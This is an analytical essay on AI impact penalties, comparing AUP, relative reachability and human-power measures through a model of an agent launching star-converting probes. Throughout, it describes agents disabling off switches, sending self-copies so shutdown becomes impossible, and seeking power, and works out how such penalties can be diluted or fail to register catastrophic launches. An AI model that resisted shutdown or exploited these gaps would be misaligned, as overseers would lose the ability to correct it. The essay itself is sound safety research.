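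Turner and colleagues give a reason to think goals are more closely linked than this. Someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly, even though hiking and flying seem unrelated. If many goals become easier or harder to achieve together, protecting a few of them protects the rest. In their gridworlds, protecting five random goals was enough to prevent a side effect.

The auxiliary goals are linked because they depend on the same things, such as the agent's time, its position and the space around it. In a world a few squares across, a crate pushed into a corner gets in the way of many goals at once, whereas probes travelling to another star don't get in the way of any goals on Earth.

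Turner's earlier argument relied instead on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Painting a few cars pink has little impact, but covering the universe in pink cars has a great deal, because so little else is possible afterwards. The same argument applies to probes that convert every star system, but only if some of the auxiliary goals could have used what the probes took. Unlike a goal of keeping the factory floor clean, a goal of doing as much computation as possible could use the matter of a billion systems.

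The 2018 version also had a safeguard that the practical version lacks. Turner proved that any action that changes the attainable utility of the agent's own goal also changes that of at least one other goal. The 2018 version included every goal that a computer could evaluate, so its set always contained an affected goal, but the practical version's list of 30 may not.

### The goal of staying switched on

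Turner also suggested an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent has not been deactivated. The idea was to measure the agent's power directly, without having to decide what the power is for.

A launch changes the attainable utility for this goal only if it changes the agent's chance of remaining on. In the model world it doesn't, so all three launches score 0. If an independent launch created a 10% chance that people would switch the agent off immediately, and the agent could do nothing to prevent this, the score would be 0.1. If the probes carried copies that counted as the same agent, the launch could raise the attainable utility by making complete shutdown impossible.

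The score does not depend on what happens to the star systems in either case. A launch that leads to a shutdown scores the same whether it converts one system or a billion.

### Goals about remote systems

The result is very different for a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step in which all the remote systems remain untouched. Before launching independent probes, the agent can achieve this goal perfectly by staying at home. Afterwards, it can receive rewards only until the probes arrive. The score is 1 if the calculation ignores the rewards from that interval, and somewhat less if it includes them. Commanded probes score 0 because the agent can still stand them down.

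At the default weight, the agent would still launch the probes for a reward of 1, and only a weight above 1 would stop it.

The wording of the goal determines whether the score depends on how many systems the probes convert. If the goal requires every system to be untouched, converting one system makes it unattainable, so converting a billion scores no higher. If the goal gives equal credit for each untouched system, converting one of three scores 1/3 and converting all three scores 1.

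A designer who includes such a goal must already have thought about remote systems. This reduces AUP's appeal, since Turner and colleagues present it as a way to avoid listing side effects one by one. But a single goal of this kind would still cover mining, contamination, collisions and any other disturbance, including some that the designer hadn't imagined.

### Why using an option already held scores little

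AUP gives a launch a score of only about 0.004 under a goal such as converting as many star systems as possible. The score is this low even though AUP penalises gains and the launch takes the agent from having converted no systems to being on course to convert a billion.

This is because the no-op's Q-value assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal optimally. For this goal, that means launching at the next step, so AUP compares launching now with launching one step later.

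If launching now has an attainable utility of V, launching one step later has 0.996V at the default discount factor. Dividing the difference, 0.004V, by 0.996V gives a score of about 0.4%. The number of systems and the travel time both cancel out, the latter because it delays both launches equally. At the default weight, the penalty is 0.0027.

Turner and colleagues describe the same effect in an example about an off switch. An agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two time steps. Its only auxiliary goal pays 1 for each step in which it is still on. They give the attainable utility as 1/(1 − γ) if the agent disables the switch immediately and γ/(1 − γ) if it first waits a step, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.996, these are 250 and 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1. The penalty would be 250 if disabling the switch were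 compared with an actual shutdown.

Their remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent compares the two futures after several steps of doing nothing instead of after one. By then, the agent that left the switch alone has shut down and can no longer earn anything from the auxiliary goal, so the difference is large.

That works because the agent has only a limited time to disable the switch. An agent that can launch probes can usually still do so later. The paper's planning agents looked ahead nine steps, and an agent that did nothing for those nine steps could still launch at the tenth, with a delay of only nine steps. The score would rise from 0.004 to about 0.037. For AUP to count the whole gain, the rollout would have to last until the agent could no longer launch.

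The score for independent probes depends on whether the goal requires control. If the goal gives reward for every converted system, no matter who directs the machines there, independent probes also score 0.004. If it gives reward only for systems that the launcher controls, independent probes score 1, because the launcher can never gain control of the systems they convert, while commanded probes still score 0.004. Under this second goal, commanded probes therefore receive almost no penalty, even though they would put the launcher in charge of the galaxy. Independent probes, which would leave nobody in charge, receive the maximum penalty for a loss.

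### Dilution in a larger set of goals

Designers would normally combine several goals, so each goal accounts for only part of the score. Suppose 30 goals have equal attainable utility, one of them requires untouched systems, and the launch ruins that one without affecting the others. The score is 1/30, or about 0.033. With the default weight, the penalty is 0.022, and the agent would accept a delay of at most five steps to avoid it. The weight would have to be above 30 to stop a launch worth 1.

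Accidentally breaking a vase at home could easily score higher than converting every star system. If three of the other 29 goals require the vase to be intact, breaking it scores 0.1, which is three times as high.

Rescaling the goal about space changes the score. If its attainable utility is ten times that of each of the 29 other goals, losing it scores 10/39, or about 0.26. If its attainable utility is a tenth of theirs, losing it scores about 0.003. Dividing by the total attainable utility makes the score independent of the units only if the designer rescales all the goals together.

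The scaling method matters just as much. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in larger worlds with a simpler formula, which divides the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals and leaves out SCALE. A goal that gives a reward of 1 per step has an attainable utility of 250 at a discount factor of 0.996, so losing one such goal out of 30 gives a penalty of 250/30, or about 8.3, before weighting. Their default agent's penalty weight had reached 0.1 by the end of training, which brings the penalty to 0.83. The same loss gives 0.022 under the earlier formula with its own default weight. Neither penalty would stop a launch with a reward of 1, but the later formula's comes close.

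Dividing by the penalty for a mild action removes almost all of the dilution. If making a paperclip lowers the attainable utility of each of the 30 goals by a thousandth, the unit of impact is 0.03, and losing one goal completely gives a penalty of about 33 units. With 300 goals, ten of them about untouched systems, losing all ten would give the same penalty.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) deals with small penalties by ranking them above the task. Its agent has five separate utilities, for deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The low-impact utility extends AUP to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. It averages over the auxiliary goals, so losing one goal out of 30 again counts as 1/30.

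Whether the agent launches the probes depends on the weights. Nayebi requires the weight on low impact to be large enough that a penalty of a given size always outweighs any possible difference in task reward. If task utility ranges from −1 to 1, a penalty of 1/30 meets this requirement only when low impact has more than 60 times the weight of the task. An agent with those weights would refuse the launch, but it would also refuse to ruin any other goal in the set, so the omelette problem returns.

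The score for a launch depends on which auxiliary goals are chosen, although Nayebi's proofs don't depend on any particular choice. If none of the goals involves remote systems, the penalty is 0 whatever its weight.

### Whether a few relevant goals are enough

Turner and colleagues speculated that, when an agent can see only part of its environment, a small sample of auxiliary goals somewhat relevant to its task would be enough to make it cautious. In their example, designers train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. They later give it a more ambitious task and keep those three goals as auxiliary goals. The agent would then incur penalties for disturbing vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment.

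Suppose a launcher's designers trained it on four goals relevant to its task: assembling probes, maintaining rockets, tracking spacecraft and delivering probes to as many systems as possible. An independent launch leaves the first three as achievable as before and brings the fourth forward by one step, so the score is about 0.001. If the designers had also trained the launcher to survey star systems in their natural condition, the launch would make that fifth goal unachievable and score about 0.2.

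Relevance is therefore the wrong test for choosing auxiliary goals. The vase example works because handling vases and cleaning can conflict with an ambitious project in the same building. A launch would mostly help with or not affect the tasks that naturally come before it. A designer would have to look for goals that a launch could ruin, which requires some of the foresight that AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

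On the AXRP podcast, Filan suggested to Turner that randomly sampled auxiliary goals are useful only if the set they are drawn from is roughly right. Turner answered that goals in the same format as the main reward should generally work well. Choosing goals this way would make a probe launcher's score depend on how its designer happened to define success.

If the main reward counts converted systems, its format includes the condition of each system, and random goals in that format will reward untouched systems as often as converted ones. Three systems allow eight combinations of converted and untouched systems, and an independent launch leaves only one of them possible, so it scores 0.44. If the main reward is for getting a rocket off the pad on schedule, random goals in the same format will concern rockets and schedules, and the launch will score about 0, even though the probes do the same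 thing in both cases.

An agent could also learn an auxiliary goal. In the larger worlds, Turner and colleagues let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary goal, and preserving it reduced the damage the agent did to patterns in its surroundings. A launcher that explored at random on Earth would collect almost no observations of other star systems, so the goal it learned would probably contain little about them.

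Auxiliary goals could also come from tasks the agent might have to do later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. The reward excludes tasks that would be impossible anyway if the agent followed a default course, such as doing nothing. Tasks that require untouched star systems would count, because doing nothing keeps them possible. But if they made up 1% of all the possible tasks, making them impossible would remove only about 1% of the reward for future tasks.

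All of these methods measure what the agent itself can do, which *Be Considerate* (2021) also points out about AUP. Turner told AXRP that the agent's abilities are easier to specify than a person's, and that preserving them gives people's interests some protection as long as people can still correct the agent. This works less well when other people could do things with the star systems that the launcher couldn't. If the launcher can only convert all of the systems or none, it starts with 4 possible outcomes, and the launch and the broken vase both score 0.17 under random goals. Future settlers who could have chosen what to do with each system separately would lose far more, but the calculation would leave out their loss.

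The table gives the scores for the model world with three systems, assuming that the agent could launch at any time, that launching uses nothing needed at home, and that the launch doesn't affect whether the agent stays switched on. The figures of 0.004 use a discount factor of 0.996, and the others ignore delay.

| Auxiliary goals | Broken vase | Inert probe | Commanded probes | Independent probes |
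|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values for all 16 outcomes | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Random values for each fact, added up | 0.063 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Random values for the eight combinations of systems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Keep the vase intact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay switched on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep all remote systems untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Convert as many systems as possible | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
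| Control as many systems as possible | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Thirty goals: one needs untouched systems, three need the vase | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 |

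## Penalising gains in the launcher's power

The goal of staying switched on is one stand-in for power. A more direct definition of power is an agent's average attainable utility over many goals. Jannes Elstner quotes this definition from Turner and Tadepalli's paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, in which a trained agent seeks power when its actions lead to states with a high average optimal value across a wide range of reward functions.

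When all 16 outcomes of the model world have random values, the agent's power is 0.667 if it can reach two outcomes and 0.941 if it can reach all 16. The scores below were calculated for this report from these figures and the published formulas. Delay again does not affect them unless a discount factor appears.

Random-goal AUP adds up the size of the change for each goal, so a gain for one goal and a loss for another both raise the penalty. The gain and loss cancel when calculating average power. This difference matters for independent probes.

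### The argument that catastrophes come from power

Turner's case for penalising power rests on his conjecture that agents whose goals don't match what people want tend to cause catastrophes because they can serve those goals better by gaining power. He calls this the catastrophic convergence conjecture. A machine told to make paperclips, for example, could make more of them with the resources people use, even though it gains nothing from the harm itself. If the conjecture is right, a designer can remove the incentive to cause a catastrophe by removing the incentive to gain power, without having to describe what people value. In a later note on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner called power-seeking the worst part of goal-directed agency.

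In 2020, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. He thought that, if it were true, penalising power in the ordinary sense of the word would have an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe. He put the chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists at 25%.

The conjecture fits commanded probes better than independent ones. An agent with almost any goal could use a fleet that obeys it. Independent probes leave the launcher with two of the 16 outcomes, and only one in eight random goals has its best outcome among those two. An agent that launches them probably has a goal that directly calls for converted systems, or has made a mistake, and neither case involves power-seeking.

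Krakovna raised this kind of problem in a comment on Turner's proposal. She imagined an AI system designing new viruses in a laboratory. One escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, which may kill most life on Earth but gives the system no power. She pointed out that many disasters people already worry about, such as accidental nuclear war, don't require anyone to take over the world. An accidental launch of independent probes would be another such disaster.

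Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, questions how strongly mathematical results support the conjecture. Several theorems, including those of Turner and colleagues, show that agents in simple models tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down. Thorstad argues that these theorems don't establish the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The weaker result even suggests that an agent would have a reason not to launch independent probes, because it would want to keep its options open.

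Turner might not count the launch as a catastrophe. In a 2020 example, he imagines someone taking over a group of stars that will always be inaccessible and jumbling them up. The physical change is enormous, but Turner says it doesn't matter to people. He presents this as an advantage of measuring power, because a measure of physical change could be dominated by distant events that affect nobody. A reader objected that it would matter a little, since astronomers would permanently lose the chance to observe the stars as they were. Star systems within a probe's range are also not permanently inaccessible, so the argument applies to a launch only if nobody would ever have wanted to use or visit them.

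### A survival goal and a week's wait

Turner first formalised the idea with staying switched on as the only auxiliary goal. He argued that AUP would then penalise an agent for accumulating resources, avoiding immediate deactivation or taking over the world. He added that if the agent compares the two futures after a week of waiting, the penalty seems to catch all the classic AI catastrophe scenarios without any information about human values.

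Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will switch the launcher off during the coming week, and that it will stay on permanently if they don't. After a week of doing nothing, the launcher has half the maximum attainable utility for survival. If it launches probes carrying copies that count as the same agent, its survival is assured, so its attainable utility doubles and the score is 1. If the probes run a simpler program that doesn't count as the agent, its chance of survival is still 50%, and the score is 0.

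If nobody would switch the launcher off for at least a month, it could wait a week and then send the same copies. Its prospects of survival would be almost the same either way, so the score would be close to 0. The test therefore gives the launch a substantial penalty only if the probes extend the launcher's own survival and the chance to send them would disappear within the week.

A launch of independent probes that leaves people free to switch off the launcher passes Turner's test with a score of 0. This is a counterexample to his claim only if converting the galaxy counts as a catastrophe, which depends on what people care about. Daniel Filan raised a similar problem with Krakovna on AXRP. He asked what distinguishes an agent deliberately causing a hurricane to hit an important city from any other change to the climate, except that people care about the city. A survival goal contains no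 information about cities or star systems, so it can protect them only when harming them also helps the agent stay switched on.

### Building a launcher and using it

So far, the agent in the model world has usually been able to launch from the start. Suppose instead that it can control only the vase, but today has a single chance to acquire a launcher that can send commanded probes to any combination of the three systems. If it does nothing, the chance passes and it can reach only two outcomes. If it acquires the launcher, it can reach all 16.

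The agent's power rises from 0.667 to 0.941. Dividing the gain of 0.275 by 0.667 gives a score of about 0.41 under random-goal AUP. RR gives 0 because the agent has lost nothing. Sending commanded probes afterwards scores about 0 under both measures, as before.

AUP therefore penalises the agent for becoming able to reach the stars, and hardly at all for going there. This is the right priority for a designer who wants to limit power. A warning at the construction stage also gives people more time to intervene than one at launch.

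At the default weight of 0.67, the penalty is still only 0.28, so an agent that earns a reward of 1 for acquiring the launcher would acquire it. The weight would have to exceed 2.4 to stop it. Letting the launcher reach more systems barely raises the score, because the score can't exceed 0.5. If the agent already controls ten yes-or-no facts at home instead of one, the score falls to about 0.0009, as it did for an independent launch.

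The score also depends on the agent having only one chance to acquire the launcher. If it could do so just as easily tomorrow, it would lose almost nothing by doing nothing today, and the score would again be close to 0. Rohin Shah, writing about Turner's proposal in the *Alignment Newsletter*, saw this as a general difficulty, because an agent that plans perfectly never learns that it can do more than it thought, so in a sense it always had whatever power it later acquires. Turner agreed, and added that people who see an agent gaining power may only be realising what it could already do.

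In a long construction project, however, small penalties can add up. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to control as many systems as possible, and pausing construction for a step delays the launch by a step. At a discount factor of 0.996, each step of construction incurs a penalty of about 0.004. The agent receives this penalty throughout the project but gets its reward only at the end. At the default weight, with a reward of 1 for launching, it would start a project only if it took no more than about 225 steps. An agent with a ready-made launcher avoids these repeated penalties, because only the launch remains.

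Launching independent probes can change how well the agent can achieve individual goals without changing its average power. Suppose the probes can leave today or never, so that the agent can reach two outcomes if it launches and two different ones if it doesn't. Its average power is 0.667 either way. Random-goal AUP still gives the launch a score of 0.40, because the agent can achieve about half of the goals better and half worse, and both kinds of change count.

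The table compares these cases. The last column counts only increases in average power, divided by the agent's power after doing nothing.

| Action | RR | Random-goal AUP | Increase in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire a launcher, with a single chance to do so | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Send commanded probes, already able to launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch independent probes, already able to launch | 0.875 | 0.29 | 0 |
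| Launch independent probes, with a single chance to do so | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Break the vase, already able to launch | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0 |

A penalty only on increases in power would not apply to either launch of independent probes. An agent that could already launch the probes loses power by launching them, because it gives up its choice over three star systems.

### Replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal

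Turner saw a weakness in the survival goal, because a very capable agent might become much better at its main task without any increase in its measured ability to survive. In 2020, he tried to fix this by rewriting the penalty in four steps.

He first made the agent's main goal its only auxiliary goal. An agent would seek power to achieve its own goal, so an increase in power should show up in its ability to achieve that goal. This also removed the need to choose other goals.

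But the penalty then covered all the reward the agent earned by doing its job. Turner's second step was to leave out the immediate reward from an action and compare only what the agent could attain afterwards. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to pursue immediate reward as hard as it can.

The third step changed the scaling. The original formula divides by what the agent could attain after doing nothing for one time step, so the penalty for a given gain shrinks as the agent becomes more powerful. Turner thought the penalty should grow instead. He suggested that a system might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 just by being more useful to its designers, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. He therefore divided by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for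 one time step.

Finally, he removed the penalty for decreases. A cautious plan often leaves the agent less able to achieve its goal than the best plan would, and he didn't want to discourage caution.

The result is the penalty in Turner's equation 5:

λ × max(E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V is the attainable utility of the agent's main goal from a given state. The agent is in state s, action a would take it to s_a, and the no-op would take it to s_∅. E is the expected value, since an action may have more than one result. Q(s, ∅) is the Q-value of the no-op for the same goal. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, the denominator is 0, and Turner's rule is to wait.

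Suppose the launcher's goal pays a reward when the probes arrive, and launching now is the best step. The launcher's attainable utility before the launch is V. One step after launching, the reward is one step closer, so the attainable utility is V/γ, where γ is the discount factor. If the launcher does nothing instead, it can still launch at the next step, so its attainable utility is still V. The numerator is V/γ − V, and the denominator is V − γV. Their ratio is 1/γ, or about 1.004 when γ is 0.996.

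The penalty is therefore about equal to the full penalty weight. V cancels out, so the penalty is the same whether the probes convert one system or a billion. It is also the same for the best step in any other task whose reward comes later, such as a robot's first step towards a cup it has to fetch.

The reward doesn't cancel out in the same way. If the reward is 1 for each converted system, a launch that converts a billion systems has a total reward of a billion before discounting, and a penalty of 0.67 at the default weight.

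The numerator, and so the penalty, is also 0 if the launch has no effect on the agent's goal or makes it harder to achieve, because equation 5 ignores decreases in attainable utility. If the whole reward comes at the moment of launch, the launch uses up the agent's only opportunity for reward, so its attainable utility falls. An agent told to get a rocket carrying independent probes off the pad would receive no penalty for doing so, whatever the penalty weight.

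The agent would receive penalties while preparing for the launch. Each step on the fastest route to the launch scores 1.004, the same as any other best step. An agent that earns 1 for launching would therefore take one preparatory step but not two at the default weight, and seven but not eight at a weight of 0.125.

Turner checked equation 5 in the gridworld with the off switch. A basic AUP agent disabled the switch and completed the level at any weight up to 1. With equation 5, the agent did so only at weights up to 0.125. Equation 5 penalised the agent for following the best route before completing the level, but not for completing it.

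That result is encouraging for the off switch, but it doesn't apply to a launcher already on the pad. Equation 5 also doesn't guarantee the tenfold gap in penalties that Turner's tuning argument depends on. Launching probes and fetching a cup have the same penalty per step, so the launch's total penalty is ten times as large only if it takes far more steps.

### The dispute over the own-goal version

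Krakovna rejected the new version, which is based on the agent's own goal, in comments on Turner's proposal. She argued that the agent's own goal usually doesn't cover the outcomes people care about, or there would be no need for a side-effect penalty, whereas random auxiliary goals have a decent chance of covering them. Random-goal AUP can easily be set up to avoid side effects by penalising decreases, but she thought the new version couldn't avoid them even in principle.

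Her pandemic example shows why. If the laboratory's system earns its reward by designing viruses, reading a biology textbook makes it better at its job and incurs a penalty. Letting a virus escape incurs none, because it doesn't improve the system's ability to design viruses. For the same reason, a household robot that accidentally launched independent probes would receive no penalty under equation 5, though it might receive one for learning to clean more efficiently.

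Turner replied that the new version was meant for a different problem. He accepted that it would perform poorly in SafeLife, a simulated world where agents are supposed to leave living patterns undisturbed, and called such approaches wildly inappropriate there. But he thought that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would know that doing so would get it into trouble. The main danger would then be that the system takes that power away. He argued that a method that can't handle power-seeking certainly can't handle both power-seeking and smaller side effects.

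This reply works better for a vase than for the probes. People can punish a robot for breaking a vase, or switch it off before it breaks another. After an independent launch, they could still switch off the launcher, but that wouldn't stop the probes, so the launcher would have to expect the consequences and care about them before it acted.

Shah objected to equation 5 and to the idea behind it. Turner wanted an agent to pursue its goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Shah couldn't see what that would mean for an agent that plans ahead, because everything it does before the final step makes it more able to succeed, except actions that bring an immediate reward. The scores above follow this pattern, with a penalty for each step of preparation and none for a launch that brings an immediate reward.

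Turner answered with the example of a factory manager who must make plenty of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity, and who can still plan and prevent problems. Turner also described three plans: making ten paperclips a day, making ten a day while taking over the planet and controlling factories that could make millions, and taking over the planet to make millions. A good measure of power should penalise the second plan even though it produces no more paperclips than the first. The equivalent for probes is an agent that surveys one star system with a fleet that could convert every star system.

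Shah thought the instruction to the manager made sense only because it named something specific. He was unsure whether repairing a broken machine, buying another factory or making the workers stay longer would count as increasing capacity. Krakovna also expected an agent with this penalty to switch between doing nothing and simply maximising its reward, depending on the penalty's weight. She suggested testing whether the agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world.

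Turner conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments against the equations, but he was still slightly more optimistic than Krakovna about using the agent's own goal for superintelligent systems. He was less optimistic that developers would use side-effect penalties in practice. Competition would tempt them to drop any safeguard that slowed their systems down, and the first developer to set the penalty too low could undo everyone else's caution. Self-replicating probes make this problem worse than most technologies would, because a single launch is enough to undo that caution.

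Turner has since added a warning to these essays that treating a reward function as a system's goal is a misconception. Reward shapes how a system behaves during training, and the trained system may not try to maximise it. The calculations here assume an agent that maximises its reward minus the penalty, so they describe what the formulas would encourage. A real system trained with those formulas might behave differently.

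### Whose power the penalty measures

Each of these versions measures what the launcher can do. Shah asked why limiting an AI system's ability to pursue its own goal should keep people able to pursue theirs. He saw one possible link, that people may be able to do about as much as they could without the system if it has little power overall. But he doubted that limiting the system's ability to achieve its own goal would keep its power low, unless the penalty was so strong that the system did nothing.

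Independent probes break that link, because what they can do doesn't count as the launcher's own ability. The launcher's power stays the same or falls while the probes take control of the galaxy. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, showed in 2020 that once an agent has built another machine, penalties of this kind still limit losses of ability but no longer limit what the other machine gains. In the model world, both RR and random-goal AUP count the choices the launcher gives up to the probes, but not what the probes become able to do.

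One alternative is to measure people's power directly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system whose sole objective is to increase this measure, so there is no separate task reward from which to subtract a penalty.

Their method starts with every goal a person might have, where a goal is a set of outcomes, any of which would satisfy it. For each goal g, the system estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it, allowing for limited information and imperfect decisions. It then combines the probabilities:

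W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

W is the person's power in bits. A person who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has 1 bit, and each further independent yes-or-no choice adds another bit. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable choices, so two certain outcomes count for more than four outcomes that each have a 50% chance.

A person who could decide the fate of the vase and all three star systems would have 4 bits of power in the model world. Breaking the vase would remove 1 bit, and launching independent probes would remove 3. Converting a billion systems would remove a billion bits, so the measure doesn't level off.

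The system's reward levels off because Heitzig and Potham give more weight to the last choices a person has. They want to stop the system from taking one person's final choice to give more choices to someone who already has plenty. With the settings from their experiment, the reward at each moment for a single person is −2^(−1.1W), which approaches 0 as the person gains power. In the model world, breaking the vase lowers this reward by 0.054 and launching independent probes lowers it by 0.42, nearly eight times as much.

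If the person also has ten yes-or-no choices at home, the same launch lowers the reward by only 0.0004. Converting a billion systems would lower it by 0.0005. The loss of a galaxy removes a billion bits but hardly affects the reward, because someone with plenty of choices on Earth is far from losing the last one.

These figures assume that the person could have decided what happened to the star systems. Someone with no access to a launcher can decide only about the vase, and so has 1 bit both before and after the launch. The measure would show no change, because it depends only on how many outcomes the person can choose between, not on which outcomes they are.

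Commanded probes could score better. If the system sends them and makes a binding commitment to direct them as the person asks, the person's power rises from 1 bit to 4. Without that commitment, the person may gain nothing, because the method assumes that people expect the worst action the system hasn't ruled out. The system therefore has a reason to hand over control of the fleet, whereas random-goal AUP would penalise the launcher for acquiring it.

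A person might also order an independent launch. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their system would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, partly because people make mistakes and partly because waiting keeps the choice open. In a minimal example with a 10% rate of human error, it asks twice and then obeys. A choice that the system always refused to carry out would not be a real choice, so it has to obey eventually, and the measure would only delay the launch.

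The experimental evidence so far comes from one small gridworld. A person behind a locked door wants to reach a square on the other side, but the system isn't told which one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The gridworld is a good test of whether the system can help someone without being told their goal, but nothing in it is irreversible on the scale of a launch.

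In the theoretical analysis, the system also had less welcome incentives. It might gain more power than the people it was helping, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. It would generally keep a pause button working, but might disable it if it considered itself very helpful.

Heitzig and Potham also leave open who should count as human when the setting is very large, and the answer could decide the result for the probes. If only people alive today count, and none of them can reach another star, an independent launch does not reduce their power. If people who might later settle the three systems also count, the launch takes away choices they would have had.

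## How delay, distance and the baseline change both scores

Most of the scores so far treat the star systems as converted from the moment the probes leave. A real journey would take at least decades, and both formulas can give later losses less weight. The scores in this section are also original calculations, but they account for the journey.

### How the journey shrinks the AUP score

Suppose an auxiliary goal pays a reward of 1 for every time step in which one particular star system is untouched. If nobody ever disturbs the system, the total discounted reward is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If probes arrive after T steps, the agent loses all the rewards from then on, which are worth γᵀ/(1 − γ). The fraction of the goal's value that the launch destroys is therefore

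γᵀ

This is also the AUP score if the agent has no other auxiliary goal.

A spacecraft would have to travel at a fifth of the speed of light to reach the nearest star in 20 years, according to *Did time begin?* (2007). At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip takes about 42 years. With one-year time steps and the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the score halves with every 173 years of travel. It is 0.845 for converting the nearest system, 0.018 for a system 1,000 years of travel away, and practically 0 for one 100,000 years away.

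The formula discounts by step, so the score depends on how long each step lasts. With daily steps, the 42-year flight takes about 15,300 steps and the score has 26 zeros after the decimal point, although the probes do the same thing on the same date. A designer can correct for this by raising the daily discount factor to 0.999989, equivalent to 0.996 per year. But 0.996 worked best in a gridworld where an episode lasted at most 20 steps, and it was never meant for interstellar distances. To give half weight to a system 10 million years away, the yearly discount factor would have to be about 0.99999993. Turner and colleagues found that factors closer to 1 made the auxiliary goals harder to learn, and at exactly 1 the total reward for this goal would be infinite.

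Distance also lowers the score when there are many goals or when one goal covers several systems. If the goal about the untouched system is one of 30 equally valuable goals, the earlier score of 0.033 falls to 0.028 for the nearest star and 0.0006 for a system 1,000 years away. If a single goal gives equal credit for three systems that the probes reach after 42, 1,000 and 100,000 years, the launch scores 0.29 instead of 1, and nearly all of that comes from the nearest system.

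Whether this affects the agent's decision depends on when it receives its own reward. If it earns a reward of 1 at launch, the penalty weight needed to prevent the launch rises from 1.18 for the nearest star to 55 for a system 1,000 years away. If it earns the reward only when the probes arrive, discounting shrinks the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so any weight above 1 prevents the launch at any distance.

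Turner acknowledged a similar limit in a comment on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). He pointed out that AUP would not register a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because an effect so far from the agent does not affect the calculation of what it can attain.

### How far ahead an inaction rollout looks

An inaction rollout simulates what happens if the agent does nothing after its latest action, and compares that with a simulation in which it does nothing from the start of that step. This detects delayed effects. For example, a vase dropped from a tall building is still intact one step later, but the simulation continues until it breaks. The two groups of researchers make the comparison differently.

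Krakovna and colleagues compare the two simulations at every future step. For each state or goal being checked, they calculate a weighted average of its value V along the simulation:

RV = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

V₀ is the value immediately after the action, V₁ is the value after one step of doing nothing, and so on. The AUP experiments make only one comparison, at the end of a nine-step rollout. Krakovna and colleagues object that this can miss later effects.

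For independent probes, the timing of the comparison makes little difference to the AUP score. Attainable utility already includes the future, and the agent can't stop the probes, so the loss appears even in an early comparison. Waiting nine years raises the score only from 0.845 to 0.876, because the probes are then nine years closer to reaching the nearest star.

The choice between a single comparison and an average over all future steps matters much more for commanded probes that convert a system unless the launcher tells them to stop. A radio signal takes about 4 years to reach the nearest star, so the launcher has about 38 years to send the order. After nine years of doing nothing, the launcher can still save the system, so the single comparison gives a score of 0. The average gives about 0.86 because it includes the years after the deadline.

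Turner and colleagues found that the length of the rollout didn't affect their results as long as it covered the relevant interaction. A few steps are enough in a gridworld, but a rollout for a probe launch would have to cover at least the 38 years before the deadline, and much longer for more distant systems. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) identify the need for a long enough window as one of the main problems with this kind of comparison.

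Lindner and colleagues criticise rollouts for assuming that the agent never acts again. If an agent jumps, for instance, the rollout gives it no chance to prepare for landing. Similarly, a launcher that intends to stop its probes receives a penalty as if it never would. The penalty is defensible because somebody might switch the launcher off before it sends the order to stop. It also gives the launcher a reason to build probes that wait for permission, because launching them scores 0.

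### Losses that don't wait for the arrival

RR has two discount factors, one for the rollout, as above, and one for reachability. Krakovna and colleagues tested reachability factors of 0.99 and 1. They call the version with a factor of 1 undiscounted, but its rollout still gives less weight to later steps.

In the model world, suppose all three systems are T steps away, the independent probes reach them together, and no later craft can overtake them. The agent immediately loses the 12 outcomes in which some systems are converted and others are not, because it can no longer choose between systems. It loses the 2 outcomes with all three untouched only when the probes arrive. The undiscounted score is

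0.75 + 0.125 × γᵀ

where γ is now the rollout's discount factor. However far away the systems are, the score never falls below 0.75. Losing control accounts for most of it, and the agent loses control at launch.

With a reachability factor of 0.99, this advantage disappears. Before the launch, the 12 mixed outcomes were T steps away, so each had a reachability of only 0.99ᵀ. If the rollout also uses 0.99, the launch scores about 0.875 × 0.99ᵀ. Breaking the vase scores (1 + 7 × 0.99ᵀ)/16, which never falls below 0.0625 because one of the outcomes that breaking it rules out is the agent's current situation. If the journey takes more than about 190 steps, breaking the vase scores higher than the launch.

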